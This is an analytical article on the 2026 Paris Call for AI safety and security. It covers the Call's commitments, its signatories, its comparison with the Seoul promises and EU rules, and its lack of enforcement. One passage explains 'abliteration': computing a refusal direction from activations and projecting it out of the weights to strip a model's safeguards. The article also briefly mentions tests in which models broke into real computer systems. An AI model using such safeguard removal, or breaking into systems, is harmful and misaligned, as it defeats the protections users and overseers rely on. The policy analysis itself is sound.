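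The Call's strongest-sounding promise, "strict compliance" with safety standards, covers only standards that national authorities set or recognize. The US government has the most power over OpenAI and Anthropic, but it did not sign the Call and relies mainly on voluntary measures. The promise therefore adds little to what these two companies already have to do at home.

Developers have a lot of discretion over independent evaluation. They support it where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and in a way that fits existing practices. A company that already invites a few outside testers could reasonably claim to comply without changing anything, and one that invites none could say that its model is not risky enough to need them.

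The shutdown clause is better because it covers training and internal use as well as released products, so it would apply to tests like those in the summer in which models broke into real computer systems. But developers decide for themselves when to use the mechanism, and they promise it only for models "within their control", which excludes copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded.

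For such copies, developers only acknowledge the danger that users will remove the safeguards. The Call mentions one method by name, "abliteration". Andy Arditi and colleagues described the technique behind it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They ran models on harmful and harmless requests, recorded the numbers inside the model, and took the difference between the two averages. This difference is a direction, *r*, that goes with refusing. Someone who has the weights can remove it from each relevant weight matrix *W*:

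W′ = W − r rᵀ W

where *r* has length one. The altered model seldom refuses and otherwise works much as before. The method needs no further training, so a developer can't prevent it by keeping its training data secret. The signatories want to address the danger while preserving the benefits of open weights, but they suggest no way to do both. A firmer clause would have been awkward for Mistral, which publishes many of its models, and for Hugging Face, whose website is where most people download open-weight models.

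ABC Color reports that governments committed to clarifying who is responsible for damage caused by AI, but in the text they only recognize the need for laws that do so. A treaty could go much further. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state must pay for damage its satellites cause on the ground, even if it was not at fault. When a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and eventually received 3 million. If an American AI model broke into a Canadian company's systems, the company would have no such rule to rely on, and the Call doesn't specify whether the developer, the operator or nobody should pay.

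The Call's part on information sharing sets no deadline for reporting an incident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The EU's AI Act also allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover. The Call is therefore weaker than the rules France, Finland and the Netherlands already have, but it adds more for Canada and Bahrain.

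The whistleblower clause is the governments' clearest promise. Employees and others with reasonable grounds may report systemic risks confidentially, without fear of legal or professional retaliation. A 2019 EU directive already protects people who report breaches of EU law, so in EU countries the clause would mainly help those who report a danger that breaks no law. But most employees of the leading developers work in the United States. A French office could receive a warning from an engineer in San Francisco but could do little if the company then dismissed her.

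### Who signed

The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

The Canadian list is more likely to be right. The Dutch list consists of France and the eight states whose leaders attended, so it was probably copied from the attendance list. Japan did not join, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). Kihara said the government was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan among the supporters, apparently by mistake. The British government's account, *PM call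 with President Macron of France* (2026), describes Burnham's part in the discussion and his plans for the G20 but mentions no signature. Britain or Sierra Leone could have signed overnight, but neither appears to have announced it.

The ten companies on the Canadian list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese laboratory. Seven companies attended the meeting, so at least three must have signed without being there. Some reports give this attendance figure as the number of companies that signed. Four civil society bodies also signed: Bengio's non-profit LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French institute of international relations.

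Only OpenAI and Anthropic among the ten clearly develop frontier models. Several of the others do quite different work, such as Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic together had 48 per cent of the compute available to the five leading American developers. The Call therefore leaves out slightly more than half of that compute and every Chinese developer.

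Macron wrote on the day that he had obtained "des engagements de tous" (commitments from everyone), according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). This was an exaggeration, since Japan declined to sign and the United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary took part.

### The Call and the Élysée proposal

Unlike the organization Macron had called for six weeks earlier, the Call has no budget, staff or votes, and it sets no date for another meeting. The closest it comes to an organization is a mechanism for cooperating on incidents, but the signatories agree only that it is worth exploring whether this would help and what it might cover. If they did create it, it might be only a list of telephone numbers.

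The phrase "international organization" appears once in the Call, in the statement that no state, company or international organization can manage all these risks alone. That doesn't rule out an organization that works with states and companies, but it is a strange place for the only mention if Macron still hoped to use the meeting to found one. The signatories do not mention the Élysée proposal, though they list earlier work they are building on, including the UN Security Council's meeting of 23 September and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the latter when it was launched at the UN on 21 September, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

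The signatories did address the second of Macron's dangers, loss of control. The common framework is to cover it, among other risks, and they want timely information on "AI control incidents". The Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists "verification" among the areas where results are urgent. The Canadian copy lacks that word, probably because it comes from a slightly different draft. This makes no practical difference, because neither version lets anyone check whether a company keeps its promises.

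The Call doesn't address concentration, the first of Macron's dangers. The signatories want advanced AI to be "widely available to all" and test results to be accessible to countries in different regions, but wide access doesn't change who makes the decisions. France had secured a mention of concentration in an earlier text, the declaration of the AI summit that Macron hosted in Paris in February 2025, which made "avoiding market concentration" a priority (CNW, 2025). About 60 countries, including China, supported the declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

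Only governments and international bodies endorsed the 2025 declaration, but the Call also needed the signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies where AI is concentrated. It would have been hard to get them to sign a clause against that concentration. France may have dropped the subject for that reason, or simply because the meeting was about safety. Either way, a safety agreement with the leading developers is a poor way to limit their power, and France would probably have to work with other governments to do that.

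### No deadlines, limits or penalties

Critics usually object that nobody can enforce the Call. It sets no date for the common framework, no level of risk at which a developer must hold back a model, and no penalty for breaking a promise. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the Élysée's communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions either. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work", because it hasn't worked before.

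The Élysée regards the Call as a first step, and the signatories write that they want to lay foundations. The Élysée also described the text as the first to bring together commitments from AI companies for an international, coordinated response to the risks of the most advanced models. But companies had made international promises about frontier models in Seoul two and a half years earlier, so this description is accurate only if it means that the Call is the first such text signed by both governments and companies.

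Macron has some reason to hope that a voluntary call can lead to more. In May 2019, he and New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, launched the Christchurch Call after a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque live on Facebook. Governments and internet companies promised to stop the spread of such videos. When another gunman broadcast an attack in Halle, Germany, that October, the companies used a new joint procedure to identify and remove copies of the video. Trump's administration did not join the call, but Joe Biden's did in 2021. Since 2024, a permanent foundation has run it.

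That precedent is encouraging for the incident warnings, but Facebook lost nothing by telling YouTube how to recognize a murderer's video. An AI developer that reports a break-in by its own model may face lawsuits, lose customers and attract regulators. Companies are more likely to share warnings about outside attackers than about their own models, unless a law requires both.

### What the Seoul promises were worth

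The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 is the best guide to how far companies will keep the promises they made in Paris. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess their frontier models, set thresholds at which the risks would become "intolerable", and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, according to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

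In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted twelve of the twenty companies as having published frameworks. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the twelve, but Mistral was not. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

Besides publishing a framework, companies promised to be open about how they applied it, and some were slow to do so. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published safety information about it only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it had kept its commitments, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

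The promise to stop is the most important, and it is also the hardest to assess because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The argument has some merit, but it also implies that a voluntary limit does little good once competitors ignore it.

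Companies sometimes hold back voluntarily. Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos Preview two months after changing its policy, and OpenAI did so when it paused training in the summer. Both companies made sacrifices, but neither gave up its competitive position.

The Seoul record suggests that companies mostly keep promises that require little of them, have a deadline and produce something outsiders can see. The public repository is therefore the most promising part of the Paris Call, because anyone will be able to see whether it exists and which companies have contributed to it, though a deadline would have made it more promising. The promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" is too vague for anyone to show that a company had broken it.

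Paris also attracted fewer of the important developers. Only five of the ten companies that signed there had been among the original sixteen signatories in Seoul: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed in Seoul but not in Paris. Z.ai's absence is a particular loss because its open-weight GLM models are not far behind the best models at hacking.

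### After the meeting

Canada's government described the Call as open to new signatures, but by early December no further signatory had attracted much notice, and the signatories had not announced a meeting to carry it out. The leaders of the 27 EU countries held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November and discussed its risks with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has long warned about them. But Macron's message afterwards was about investing more, deciding faster and giving European companies their first big contracts, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). He then announced a meeting in Paris on 2 December, with the Dutch prime minister, for the founders of technology companies.

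Countries that did not sign the Call are pursuing similar work elsewhere. Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to host an AI summit soon and build on the Hiroshima process, the voluntary principles and code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 adopted under Japan's leadership in 2023. Britain and Canada had already renewed their partnership on AI security in the autumn, with plans for compatible standards, staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They will also share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The partnership has a more definite programme than the Call and allows Britain to do much of what the Call promises without signing it.

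The UN co-hosted the next international meeting on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. The day before, the UN's scientific panel published a brief that bears on the subject missing from the Call. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's argument that countries can benefit from AI without a frontier model, by building narrower systems or adapting open-weight models with rented compute and local data. The panel considers data the most reusable investment and the one that now gets the least money. A country that followed this advice would depend less on a few companies for its everyday services but would still have no say over the frontier models.
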